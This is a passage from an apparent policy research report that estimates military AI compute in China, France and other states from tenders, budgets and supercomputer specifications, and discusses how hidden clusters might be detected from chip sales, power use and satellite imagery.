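The evidence for the whole range is very weak. The most important inputs are guesses about how agencies divide their cloud spending and how much classified work goes unreported, and none of the inputs is a count of actual chips. The high end equals only about 0.5 percent of the hyperscalers' chips. If the hyperscalers have set aside 1 percent, or 284,000 H100e, without disclosing it, the true figure is almost twice the high end.

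## Estimating China's military compute from tenders

PLA units publish tenders for many of the computers they want to buy, though the PLA releases nothing like the Pentagon's hardware lists. Public tenders from 2019 to 2025 add up to very roughly 3,000 to 11,000 H100e. After adjusting for unfilled orders, secret purchases and Chinese chips, a reasonable estimate is that PLA units own 3,000 to 66,000 H100e. Counting rented compute and defense-linked universities could raise the upper end to about 150,000.

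### From request to delivery

When a PLA unit buys a computer through a public tender, it first publishes a request and later an award notice naming the winning supplier. There is normally no public record of the delivery.

The PLA publishes its requests as procurement announcements, disclosures of procurement intent, requests for quotations and open tenders (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026). A disclosure of intent describes a purchase the buyer is still planning, so the same server could appear again in a later tender. The publishers include individual units, military academies and the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA advertises openly in part to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defense industry.

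The notices can be very specific. *比价文件* (2026), a price-comparison document from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), describes a single portable server with a Chinese Phytium processor, at least 128 gigabytes of memory, a DVD drive and a pull-along case. The server has no accelerator, so it adds nothing to the count. NUDT gave the supplier 30 days to deliver it to Changsha and required the supplier to keep all information about the buyer confidential.

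An award is better evidence than a request, because a supplier has agreed to deliver. Chinese law also requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill the order before they announce the winner, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). That rule clearly applies to civilian universities, but it may not bind PLA units, which buy under their own regulations.

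A tally of tenders can count the same purchase twice, because some orders fail and are relisted. After the United States tightened export controls, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, could not complete some of its bids for American chips and had to relist them in another form, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

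### The WireScreen and CSET studies

The largest public study of the PLA's chip purchases is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific accelerator. WireScreen examined 20 purchases in detail and traced 374 companies behind the transactions, from listed firms to shell companies with one employee.

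The A100 appears in 177 of the 540 records, and the A800, a version that Nvidia made to comply with the first export controls, appears in 70. Together they account for nearly half of the records. The H100 appears in 58 and the H800, its Chinese version, in 17. Most of the remaining 220 or so records presumably name other models, though one record can name several. The buyers came from every major service branch, and the Cyberspace Force bought the most.

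The Wire China, a news site that covered WireScreen's study, wrote that the records do not indicate whether the export-controlled items ever reached the military. The study's title goes further than the records, stating that the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips, as does WireScreen analyst John Costello, who told The New York Times that the data showed this "directly and irrefutably".

The other main body of evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues then studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Both datasets exclude classified documents and cover far more than chips, including drones, robots and software.

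In April 2026, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They report hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say their documents do not allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. They promised a fuller study of the PLA's compute requests, but it was not among the newest reports on CSET's website in October 2026.

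CSET's award notices provide a ceiling on spending. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 give a contract value, totaling $535.5 million. If the other contracts were the same size on average, the total would be about $730 million. Shenzhen University paid 769,800 yuan for three H100s in September 2026, or about $36,000 each. At that price, $730 million would buy about 20,000 H100e. Some of the money went to drones, software and other purchases, so the true figure for these two years of public awards must be far lower. The dataset lacks some notices from early 2023, but adding them would not change the estimate much.

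### How large the orders are

Most orders with a known number of chips are tiny. The examples below come from The New York Times, McFaul and Bresnick, Baptista, and Burgiss (2025), in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*.

| Date | Buyer | Order | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Cyberspace Force unit | Four A100 servers | Request |
| July 2024 | Central Military Commission logistics department | Servers with four H100s | Intent to buy |
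| January 2025 | Same department | One server with eight H100s | Intent to buy |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | Sixteen H100s | Request |
| October 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Two H200s | Purchase record |

The laboratory wanted its sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of Chinese language models. The Cyberspace Force unit required its servers to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Sixteen chips are enough to run a large model for a small team or adapt an existing one, but far too few to train a leading model from scratch.

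Contract values also suggest small orders. The average in CSET's data is about $256,000. The Wire China found an average of about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000, in a different set of contracts that Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won from military-linked buyers since 2022. That would buy about seven H100s. It could instead buy about 20 A100s at the 86,000 yuan each that Wuhan University of Technology paid in 2026, with nothing left for servers.

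### Converting the requests to H100e

Applying these order sizes to WireScreen's 540 records gives an illustrative estimate. Sixteen chips per request matches the laboratory's order in May 2025. Sixty-four chips per request is a high assumption, since even the four A100 servers would contain only 32 chips if each had eight.

$$540 \times 16 = 8{,}640 \text{ chips} \qquad 540 \times 64 = 34{,}560 \text{ chips}$$

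If all of them were A100s, at 0.315 H100e each, the total would be about 2,700 to 11,000 H100e.

Treating every chip as an A100 is a fair approximation. The result is again about 2,700 to 11,000 H100e if each chip in the 75 records for the H100 and H800 counts as one H100e, each chip in the 247 records for the A100 and A800 as 0.315, and each chip in the other records as 0.06, roughly the value of Nvidia's older V100. If the unidentified chips were as fast as A100s, the total would be about 3,500 to 14,000 H100e. The estimate depends much more on the number of chips per request than on the mix of models.

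The calculation assumes that suppliers filled every request exactly once, which they did not. If half of the requests were duplicates or failures, the low figure falls to about 1,400 H100e. Some of the chips from 2019 and 2020 have probably also reached the end of their working lives.

Other gaps in the data make the estimate too low. The PLA presumably buys its most sensitive computers through secret tenders. WireScreen's records end in 2025, so they miss a year in which newer chips became available. Military buyers also often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, and a notice that lists only the server would not be among the 540. A PLA unit in Nanjing put four Nvidia workstations into a contract for building work, according to The Wire China.

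The largest omission is probably Chinese chips.

### Whether the PLA relies on Nvidia

Nvidia disputes that its chips matter to the Chinese military. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the tenders list. He said China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

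The tenders are good evidence against the strong version of this claim. PLA units kept asking for Nvidia chips by name for years after export controls made them harder to get, and some wanted them for operational work such as password cracking. A plausible reason is that Chinese chips are not as good. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD.

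But the PLA could want some Nvidia chips and still use mostly Chinese ones. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA requests require domestic technology, and The New York Times cites the Jamestown Foundation, a policy group, which analyzed military contracts in which Huawei's chips were a key selling point. Some of the small Nvidia orders may not be for computing power, since a unit could buy a few chips to study their weaknesses or copy them.

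Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls, and the CSET researchers favor tighter ones, so each side stresses the part of the record that suits it. But Nvidia's argument implies a higher estimate of military compute, because if the PLA relies mainly on Huawei, a count of requests for Nvidia chips misses most of what it has. "Millions to spare" describes the national supply, not how many chips the PLA has bought. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 total about 710,000 H100e for all customers.

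### Large machines at the defense university

In the largest contract in WireScreen's study, NUDT awarded the distributor Digital China 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes. That is more than 200 times the average award in The Wire China's data.

The type of chip is unclear, but the contract price limits how much compute the cluster could have. At the prices Chinese universities paid in 2026, the full amount would buy about 1,540 H100s, or 4,600 A100s (equivalent to 1,450 H100s). The cluster therefore has at most about 1,500 H100e, and less once servers and networking are paid for. If the nodes contain only CPUs, it has none. The limit is approximate because prices may have been different when NUDT signed the contract.

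NUDT also designed the Tianhe series of supercomputers. Tianhe-2 led the TOP500 list from 2013 to 2015, and its upgraded version has a peak of about 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second. Even if it ran 16-bit work twice as fast, it would equal about 200 H100e. It is in a national supercomputing center in Guangzhou that serves civilian researchers, so it falls under the exclusion for civilian science machines despite its military designer. Newer Tianhe machines are presumably much faster, but it is hard to say how much AI compute they add without reliable chip specifications.

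Tenders for building work can also help indicate how much compute a site could hold. The National University of Defense Technology's *直接面向市场比价采购项目* (2026) is a request for design services for a data center that its college of electronic science wants to put in a former library from 1981. An existing 1,250 kilovolt-ampere substation outside can supply at most about 1.25 megawatts. At the 480 H100e per megawatt that Huawei gets at Horinger, this would power about 600 H100e. The floor can carry only 250 to 300 kilograms per square meter, so it is poorly suited to heavy racks of AI servers. The site may have other power supplies, but nothing in the request suggests a large AI cluster.

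### Rented compute and state-owned clouds

PLA units can also rent chips, which leaves even less evidence than buying them. In July 2024, one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster and required the supplier to be able to provide V100 or A100 GPUs, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Ten million core-hours equals about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, but the number of GPUs is unknown.

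In a larger deal, the Joint Logistics Support Force, the PLA's supply branch, awarded Paratera a framework contract for GPU hours worth 20 million yuan. Paratera is a listed company that sells computing time. For comparison, Northwestern Polytechnical University paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each. If that paid for one server, the price was about 95,000 yuan per chip per year. At that price, the Paratera contract would pay for about 210 H100e for one year.

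The companies that could supply such compute own far more of it than the tenders suggest. A Reuters review cited by AsiaOne found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. By comparison, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. A PLA unit with a budget and a discreet supplier could therefore rent plenty of capacity.

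State-owned telecom companies may also supply compute to the military. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) reports that China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang operates at least four data centers and provides services to bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. This doesn't show how many AI chips those bodies use, if any, since the services could be ordinary networking or storage. Military researchers could also use hardware at the state's supercomputing centers. One such center has kept acquiring Nvidia products despite American sanctions, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

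PLA contractors could also use chips outside China. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese firms have used Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, a practice that new American rules are meant to stop. A count of chips in China would miss any that a PLA contractor rented this way, because they would be part of another country's compute.

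### Where the military ends

It is usually possible to tell whether the Pentagon owns a machine, but military ownership is harder to establish in China, where the government has spent years trying to make military and civilian resources easier to combine. Its policy of military-civil fusion encourages the PLA to draw on civilian companies and universities and opens defense contracts to new suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that had won at least two AI-related PLA contracts were companies with no declared state ownership, although state-owned defense groups and research institutions still dominated among the top contract winners.

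Selling to the PLA doesn't make a company's chips military, since by that standard much of the American cloud industry would count as military too. Universities are harder to classify, especially the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have close ties to the defense industry. They are not military academies, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helps fund them. Northwestern Polytechnical, one of the seven, does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, but the two H200s it bought in October 2026 went to its management school.

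The Wire China interviewed a graduate of Beihang University, another of the seven, who thought that only a small part of the university's work was military and compared it to American universities with Pentagon contracts. In 2019, 24 percent of Beihang's employed graduates worked for defense contractors. The political scientist Tyler Jost thinks the two countries differ in an important way because the Communist Party controls China's universities, which could let the state redirect their computers. His argument is about what China could do in a crisis, and it applies to nearly every large cluster in the country.

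An estimate of China's military compute depends partly on which universities it includes. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examines 54 Tsinghua University procurement records covering seven months, which include A100s and H100s. Tsinghua is one of China's main centers of civilian AI research, so counting all its chips as military would mostly add civilian compute. But leaving out every university would miss the ones that design weapons.

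A narrow definition includes only accelerators that PLA units and nuclear weapons laboratories own. A broad definition adds the Seven Sons universities, the state-owned defense groups, military universities such as NUDT, and commercial compute that the PLA rents or reserves. WireScreen's 540 records don't fit the narrow definition perfectly, because they include military academies, which the public totals don't separate out.

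### A range for China

The table's estimate for the low definition is the H100e from public requests, multiplied by an assumed factor to account for secret purchases and Chinese chips.

| Low definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per request (assumed) | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Part of requests filled (assumed) | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| From public requests, H100e | 1,400 | 3,300 | 11,000 |
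| Secret purchases and Chinese chips, as a multiple of the row above (assumed) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total H100e** | **about 3,000** | **about 13,000** | **about 66,000** |
| Share of 40 million H100e | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.17% |

The weakest input is the multiple used to account for secret purchases. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the PLA secretly buys one chip or twenty for every chip it buys through public tenders.

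Tenders are of little use for the high definition because they leave out most of the compute that defense companies and cloud providers own. Assuming a share of the national total is simpler. If China still has 6 to 10 percent of the world's compute, it has 2.4 to 4 million H100e, or about 3 million.

| High definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of China's compute (assumed) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
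| **H100e** | **6,000** | **30,000** | **150,000** |
| Share of 40 million H100e | 0.015% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

American figures offer a rough check on these percentages. The central estimate for chips that US defense and intelligence agencies buy or rent, plus the machines at the weapons laboratories, is about 170,000 H100e, or about 0.6 percent of the compute in the United States. The central case for China assumes a somewhat higher percentage under a broader definition, and the high case assumes more than eight times the American percentage. China might well give its military a larger share, since it has less compute and the state has more control over who gets it.

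Both ranges depend on a clear boundary between military and civilian data centers, which Beijing might not accept. If it could claim a military exemption for any data center that does some work for the PLA, much of the 3 million H100e could go undeclared.

No public tender describes anything close to a frontier-scale cluster. NUDT's 474 nodes would have at most about 1.5 percent of the compute needed, and the high estimate of 66,000 H100e for PLA-owned chips would fall short even if every chip were on one site. A secret cluster of frontier scale would probably not appear in tenders, but its builder would still need chips and electricity, which are easier to look for.

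## France, Britain and other states

French defense bodies own at least 2,700 H100e and probably about 6,000, including a classified AI supercomputer of unpublished size. For Britain, Israel, Russia, India, South Korea and Japan, the evidence is so thin that any total rests mostly on assumptions. A rough range for all seven countries combined is 10,000 to 120,000 H100e, or 0.03 to 0.3 percent of the 40 million H100e that chip designers had sold by September 2026.

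### Asgard

France's defense ministry took the unusual step of publicly announcing a classified computer built for AI. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, presented the plan at an arms fair in June 2024 but declined to give the machine's capacity, C4ISRNET reported. That October, the ministry awarded the contract to the American computer maker HPE and the French telecom company Orange. In its announcement, *Le ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants se dote de la* (2024), the ministry promised delivery in autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year.

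The machine, called Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just west of Paris. France inaugurated it on September 4, 2025, according to press reports collected in OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). It entered service that same month, according to a French Senate report summarized in Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*.

Asgard is meant to train and adapt models on data that can't leave a secure network. It has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance maintain it. Before Asgard arrived, Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' AI agency, said the ministry had no comparable capacity for secret data (the ministry's *Bertrand Rondepierre*). Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense* lists recognizing targets in images, detecting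 drones and identifying radar emitters among its uses.

Lecornu also planned to offer computing time to French defense companies and other ministries, including the higher education ministry. Asgard still counts entirely as owned compute, because the defense ministry controls the machine no matter who uses it.

The ministry's announcement gives neither a chip count nor a price, and Army Recognition describes only a "dense cluster" of accelerators. The cluster's size therefore has to be estimated from indirect evidence, starting with the budget. *Audition de la MINARM* (2025), ANOCR's summary of a hearing with the minister, puts AI funding in the 2026 French defense budget at €400 million, 33 percent more than the year before. That implies about €300 million in 2025, or $345 million at an assumed $1.15 per euro.

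At the $50,000 per H100e used for earlier American purchases, a third of the 2025 money would have bought 2,300 H100e for Asgard. A tenth would have bought about 700, and the whole amount 6,900. The highest figure is generous for a single year, since the AI budget also pays for staff, research and weapons programs, but the ministry may have spread the cost of Asgard over several years.

A remark by Rondepierre offers a weak check. In January 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that retraining a large language model for defense in a reasonable time would take all of the "current" computer, according to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). Asgard had not arrived yet, so he may have meant an older machine, though he also talked about the one "we are currently buying". Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

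$$\text{training time} \approx \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}}{\text{chips} \times \text{operations per second achieved by each chip}}$$

If the model has 70 billion parameters and each H100 achieves 400 trillion operations per second, the agency could train it on 2 trillion tokens in 35 days with 700 H100s, 11 days with 2,300 or less than 4 days with 6,900. If Rondepierre did mean Asgard, his remark fits the low and central figures better than the high one. But a model ten times larger would fit the high one, so the remark doesn't rule much out.

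### The atomic energy commission's machines

The French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) does civilian research and designs France's nuclear warheads. Its military division simulates the warheads on a supercomputer called EXA1, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris. This report counts EXA1 as military and lists it on a separate line, as it does with the American weapons laboratories' machines.

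EXA1 has two parts, which differ enormously in AI compute. The newer one, EXA1-HE, has 672 nodes with Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, according to Wiber (2025), in *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update*. Wiber gives the GPUs' combined peak as 180 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second but not their number. Nvidia rates each one at about 67 trillion, so the number can be calculated:

$$\frac{180{,}000}{67} \approx 2{,}690 \text{ GPUs} \qquad \frac{2{,}690}{672} \approx 4 \text{ per node}$$

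CALMIP's *Supercalculateur KAIROS 2025-2031* describes a civilian machine in Toulouse that also has four GPUs in each Grace Hopper node. At four GPUs per node, EXA1-HE has 2,688 GPUs, or about 2,700 H100 equivalents, which is about 6 percent of El Capitan's total.

EXA1-HE had 477 nodes at its first delivery and has grown since, according to Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*. The original node count leaves out 780 GPUs. The CEA's program director also mentioned AI needs at the time, so the machine may do some AI work alongside its simulations.

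The older part, EXA1-HF, has 6,912 nodes with two AMD processors each and no accelerators. It counts as zero H100e under the rule for processor-only machines, but would add very little even without that rule. Its peak is 36 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second. Ordinary processors typically run 32-bit arithmetic twice as fast, which would give 72 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, about the 8-bit peak of 36 H100s. TOP500's *CEA-HF* entry lists a power draw of almost 5 megawatts. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, that power could run about 3,400 GPUs.

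The CEA also runs a shared center for defense companies whose work is too confidential for its ordinary industrial computers. Wiber lists 48 nodes there with four A100s each. These 192 chips add 60 H100e. The center had four industrial partners in October 2025.

A much larger civilian machine, Alice Recoque, is due on the same site. France, the Netherlands and Greece are funding it with a European supercomputing body, and it will cost €554 million over five years, according to the CEA. It is for open science and does not count as military. The CEA has added 24 megawatts of power for it, which would support about 20,000 H100e at Stargate Abilene's ratio of 860 H100e per megawatt. That is over seven times as much as EXA1-HE. If a military exemption covered the whole site instead of only the defense building, Alice Recoque could go undeclared too.

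### If Asgard is the largest in Europe

In the October 2024 announcement, the ministry called Asgard the most powerful classified supercomputer "dedicated to AI" in Europe, but then simply the largest classified one in Europe. If the broader claim is true and EXA1-HE is classified, Asgard is larger than EXA1-HE and so exceeds 2,700 H100e. The narrower claim is easier to believe because it could be true even if Asgard were smaller than EXA1-HE, which is mainly for simulation.

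Nobody outside the governments concerned can check either version. Rondepierre said countries are hard to compare because every nation talks about AI "without ever saying too much about it".

The record may not have been hard to set. TOP500 counts each Grace Hopper chip as 204 cores, 72 in the processor and 132 in the GPU. It lists 2,121,600 cores for a civilian research machine in Switzerland, which works out to 10,400 chips, more than Asgard would have even in the high case. A similar calculation from TOP500's *Jean Zay H100* entry gives 1,456 H100s for the newest part of Jean Zay, a French civilian machine. Asgard probably resembles a good national research computer more than a company's AI data center.

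If the claim is right, it also limits how much classified AI compute other European governments could have had in 2025. If Asgard had 2,300 H100e, ten other classified AI machines in Europe would together have had less than 23,000, under 0.06 percent of today's world total. If Asgard had 6,900, the limit would be 69,000, or 0.17 percent. No single site would come near the frontier-scale threshold in either case.

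This limit has large gaps, since it doesn't cover rented cloud capacity, simulation machines or any computer that another government has kept secret from France. It could also be out of date already. At $40,000 per H100e, matching a 2,300 H100e machine would cost $92 million, which many defense ministries could afford.

Rondepierre told the committee that Asgard would be obsolete within a few years, and the ministry has started planning future AI supercomputers with the CEA's weapons division and the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE. The ministry intends to spend more than €2 billion on defense AI by 2030. Even if all €2 billion went to computing, it would buy about 58,000 H100e at $40,000 each, a little over half of a frontier-scale cluster. Future chips will be cheaper, but much of the money will go to other things.

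The French Senate report described the country's military AI effort as insufficient, but Rondepierre said resources were not a real problem at this stage. He acknowledged that more machines would let his engineers work faster.

### Britain, Israel and countries without a count

The estimate has no count of military accelerators for the other states because little evidence went into this part of it. The gap doesn't mean that these governments have published nothing or own very little compute. Two cloud contracts do suggest an order of magnitude.

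Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google in September 2025 for a cloud that can run without an internet connection. If the contract lasts five years and a fifth of the money pays for accelerators, at $20,000 per H100e per year, that share would rent about 1,100 H100e. The estimate has no figure for Britain's nuclear weapons establishment or its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, each of which could easily own more than 1,100 H100e.

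Israel's government chose Google and Amazon in 2021 for a cloud contract called Nimbus, reportedly worth $1.2 billion. Spread over seven years, with the same assumptions, that sum would rent about 1,700 H100e. The contract serves civilian ministries as well as the defense establishment, so the military's share is smaller. But Israel's intelligence units may have other arrangements, and a war could raise their use well above the level expected when the contract was signed.

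The estimate has no figures for Russia, India, South Korea or Japan. Russia's forces would have to get Nvidia chips through smugglers or intermediaries, because export controls prohibit direct sales. The estimate also has no separate entry for NATO. The alliance's agencies may rent or own some accelerators, but most of the compute available to NATO belongs to its members, so adding an alliance total to the national ones would count many chips twice.

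### Why "sovereign AI" is not military AI

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, companies appear to own most of the government-backed projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", and the category overlaps with the neoclouds. The projects therefore probably don't fill these gaps.

In October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs. About 50,000 were for the government's civilian AI program, and most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. None of these allocations was for the armed forces.

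Counting sovereign AI as military would greatly inflate the estimate. Chip designers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, of which Nvidia probably sold close to 9 million. Sovereign AI's 15 percent share of Nvidia's sales is about 1.3 million H100e, almost fifty times the central estimate for the seven countries.

The word "sovereign" doesn't help sort the projects, because the Pentagon uses it for its own planned data centers and the French ministry uses it for Asgard. A defense ministry could well rent part of a sovereign AI project, and that part would count as dedicated or shared compute.

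### A combined range

France is the only country in this section with enough evidence for a separate estimate. The estimate includes Asgard and the machines at the CEA, plus an assumed amount for the DGSE, rented capacity and the ministry's 15 smaller data and AI centers.

The estimate for the other six countries scales France's compute by defense spending. Together they spent about seven times as much on defense as France did in 2024, by common estimates. The low, central and high cases use a quarter, half and all of France's compute per dollar of defense spending. Half seems reasonable for the central case because a nuclear weapons program accounts for almost half of the French total, and Japan and South Korea have no such program.

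| H100e, September 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA defense machines | 2,750 | 2,750 | 2,750 |
| Asgard (estimated from budget) | 700 | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| Other French defense compute (assumed) | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| **France** | **about 3,500** | **about 6,000** | **about 15,000** |
| Britain, Israel, Russia, India, South Korea and Japan (scaled from France) | 6,000 | 21,000 | 103,000 |
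| **Total** | **about 10,000** | **about 27,000** | **about 120,000** |
| Share of 40 million H100e | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

Only the first row is based on published hardware. Defense spending is a crude guide to compute, particularly for Russia, which is spending heavily on a war and can't buy chips freely. The table also excludes Germany, Saudi Arabia and other countries with large defense budgets. The high total leaves some room for them, since the six countries probably don't all buy as much compute for their size as France does in its high case.

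## Checking for clusters that nobody has disclosed

A secret cluster might not appear in any tender, contract or hardware list, but it would still need chips, electricity and a building, and outsiders can look for all three. In the United States, the evidence makes a hidden government cluster of 100,000 H100e unlikely, though one NSA site may have enough power for it. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100e is more plausible. Outsiders have much weaker evidence about chips spread over many small sites or reserved inside commercial data centers.

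### Chips without a known owner

The simplest test is to subtract the chips with known owners from all the chips sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to named companies at the end of 2025. Official purchases by Chinese companies account for another 1.12 million, which leaves 3.36 million H100e with no known owner.

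Ordinary buyers probably own most of this remainder. Sovereign AI projects bought about 1.3 million H100e in 2025, and smugglers had taken roughly 660,000 to China. If all of those chips are in the remainder, 1.4 million H100e are left for everyone else. Epoch AI says that group includes at least dozens of neoclouds. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

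A limit of a million H100e is ten times the frontier-scale threshold, and even that limit is uncertain. For example, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue from about 11 percent in 2024 to about 13 percent in 2025 because Meta's capital spending had grown. Nvidia probably sold close to 9 million H100e in 2025, so this change cut the remainder by about 180,000. The central estimate for everything US defense and intelligence agencies could have bought, including the weapons laboratories' machines, is only slightly larger, at 190,000. An error of 5 percent in the world total would be another million H100e.

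The world's stock of AI compute has also roughly doubled since then. If the unexplained part has grown at the same rate, this test could now miss about 2 million H100e.

Sales reports don't help in finding undisclosed clusters. The Nvidia customer disclosures that Epoch AI compiled have no line for the US government or defense. Nvidia also sells much of its hardware through server makers and distributors and books the sale when they receive it, so its accounts may not show the final customer. Server makers announce some government machines, as HPE did for Los Alamos, but those announcements don't reveal any secret ones.

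Governments could search more effectively with the suppliers' private records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using documents from companies that supply other specialized data-center parts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5 percent would be 600,000 H100e today, enough for six frontier-scale clusters. The estimate is for a hypothetical agreement, and nobody has tried a search on this scale.

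### How much power a hidden cluster would need

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole AI data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling use power too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts:

$$100{,}000 \times 700 \text{ W} \times 2 = 140 \text{ MW}$$

Two other sources give similar results. According to Pilz and colleagues, xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 150 megawatts per 100,000. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts from the power that H100 servers use in practice, about 1 kilowatt per chip, and adds 60 percent for cooling, which gives 160 megawatts per 100,000 chips.

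Newer Nvidia chips need less power for the same compute. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had grown to 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 megawatts of IT power (the power for computing equipment alone) by late November 2026. Total power at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks is about 1.3 times their IT power, and the last column of the table uses that ratio.

| Example site | H100e per megawatt of IT power | Total power for 100,000 H100e |
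|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,180 | 110 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 790 | 165 MW |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 480 | 270 MW |

Public reports give power figures for two NSA sites. The agency's data center at Bluffdale, Utah, reportedly has 65 megawatts. Its newer computing complex at Fort Meade, Maryland, reportedly started with 60 megawatts and a 150-megawatt substation. These figures are more than a decade old, and either site may have added capacity since.

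| Site | Reported power | H100s it could run | H100e with recent Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 65 MW | 46,000 | 60,000 |
| Fort Meade, initial load | 60 MW | 43,000 | 55,000 |
| Fort Meade, whole substation | 150 MW | 107,000 | 138,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates of what the NSA has, because they assume that the sites contain only AI accelerators. The NSA built the Utah center largely to store data, and the Fort Meade substation also serves offices. The agency designed both sites before AI servers needed so much power and cooling per rack, so filling them with current chips would probably require rebuilding much of the interior. The $9 billion request for the CIA and the NSA includes money to develop federal data centers, which may suggest that the existing ones are short of space or power.

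The Utah data center's reported power is too low to run a frontier-scale cluster. Fort Meade could run one, but only if AI chips used most of its substation's capacity. The test doesn't cover the CIA or other agencies. Checking them would require power figures for their data centers.

### What images, permits and grid records show

A large new data center is easy to distinguish from a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates the site's power from the type, number and size of the cooling units. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which gives their number and capacity, and often the owner and building plans.

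Epoch AI's cooling model estimates power fairly well. Its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures. But the model depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, and the model returned an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside.

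Satellite images don't show what is inside a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are also hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* agrees that images can't show chips, but argues that they can confirm construction and support a broad estimate of capacity. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found that company announcements didn't always match the activity visible in the images.

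When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner has bought. There would be no such data for a secret intelligence site, so an image could at best show how much compute the site's power supply could support.

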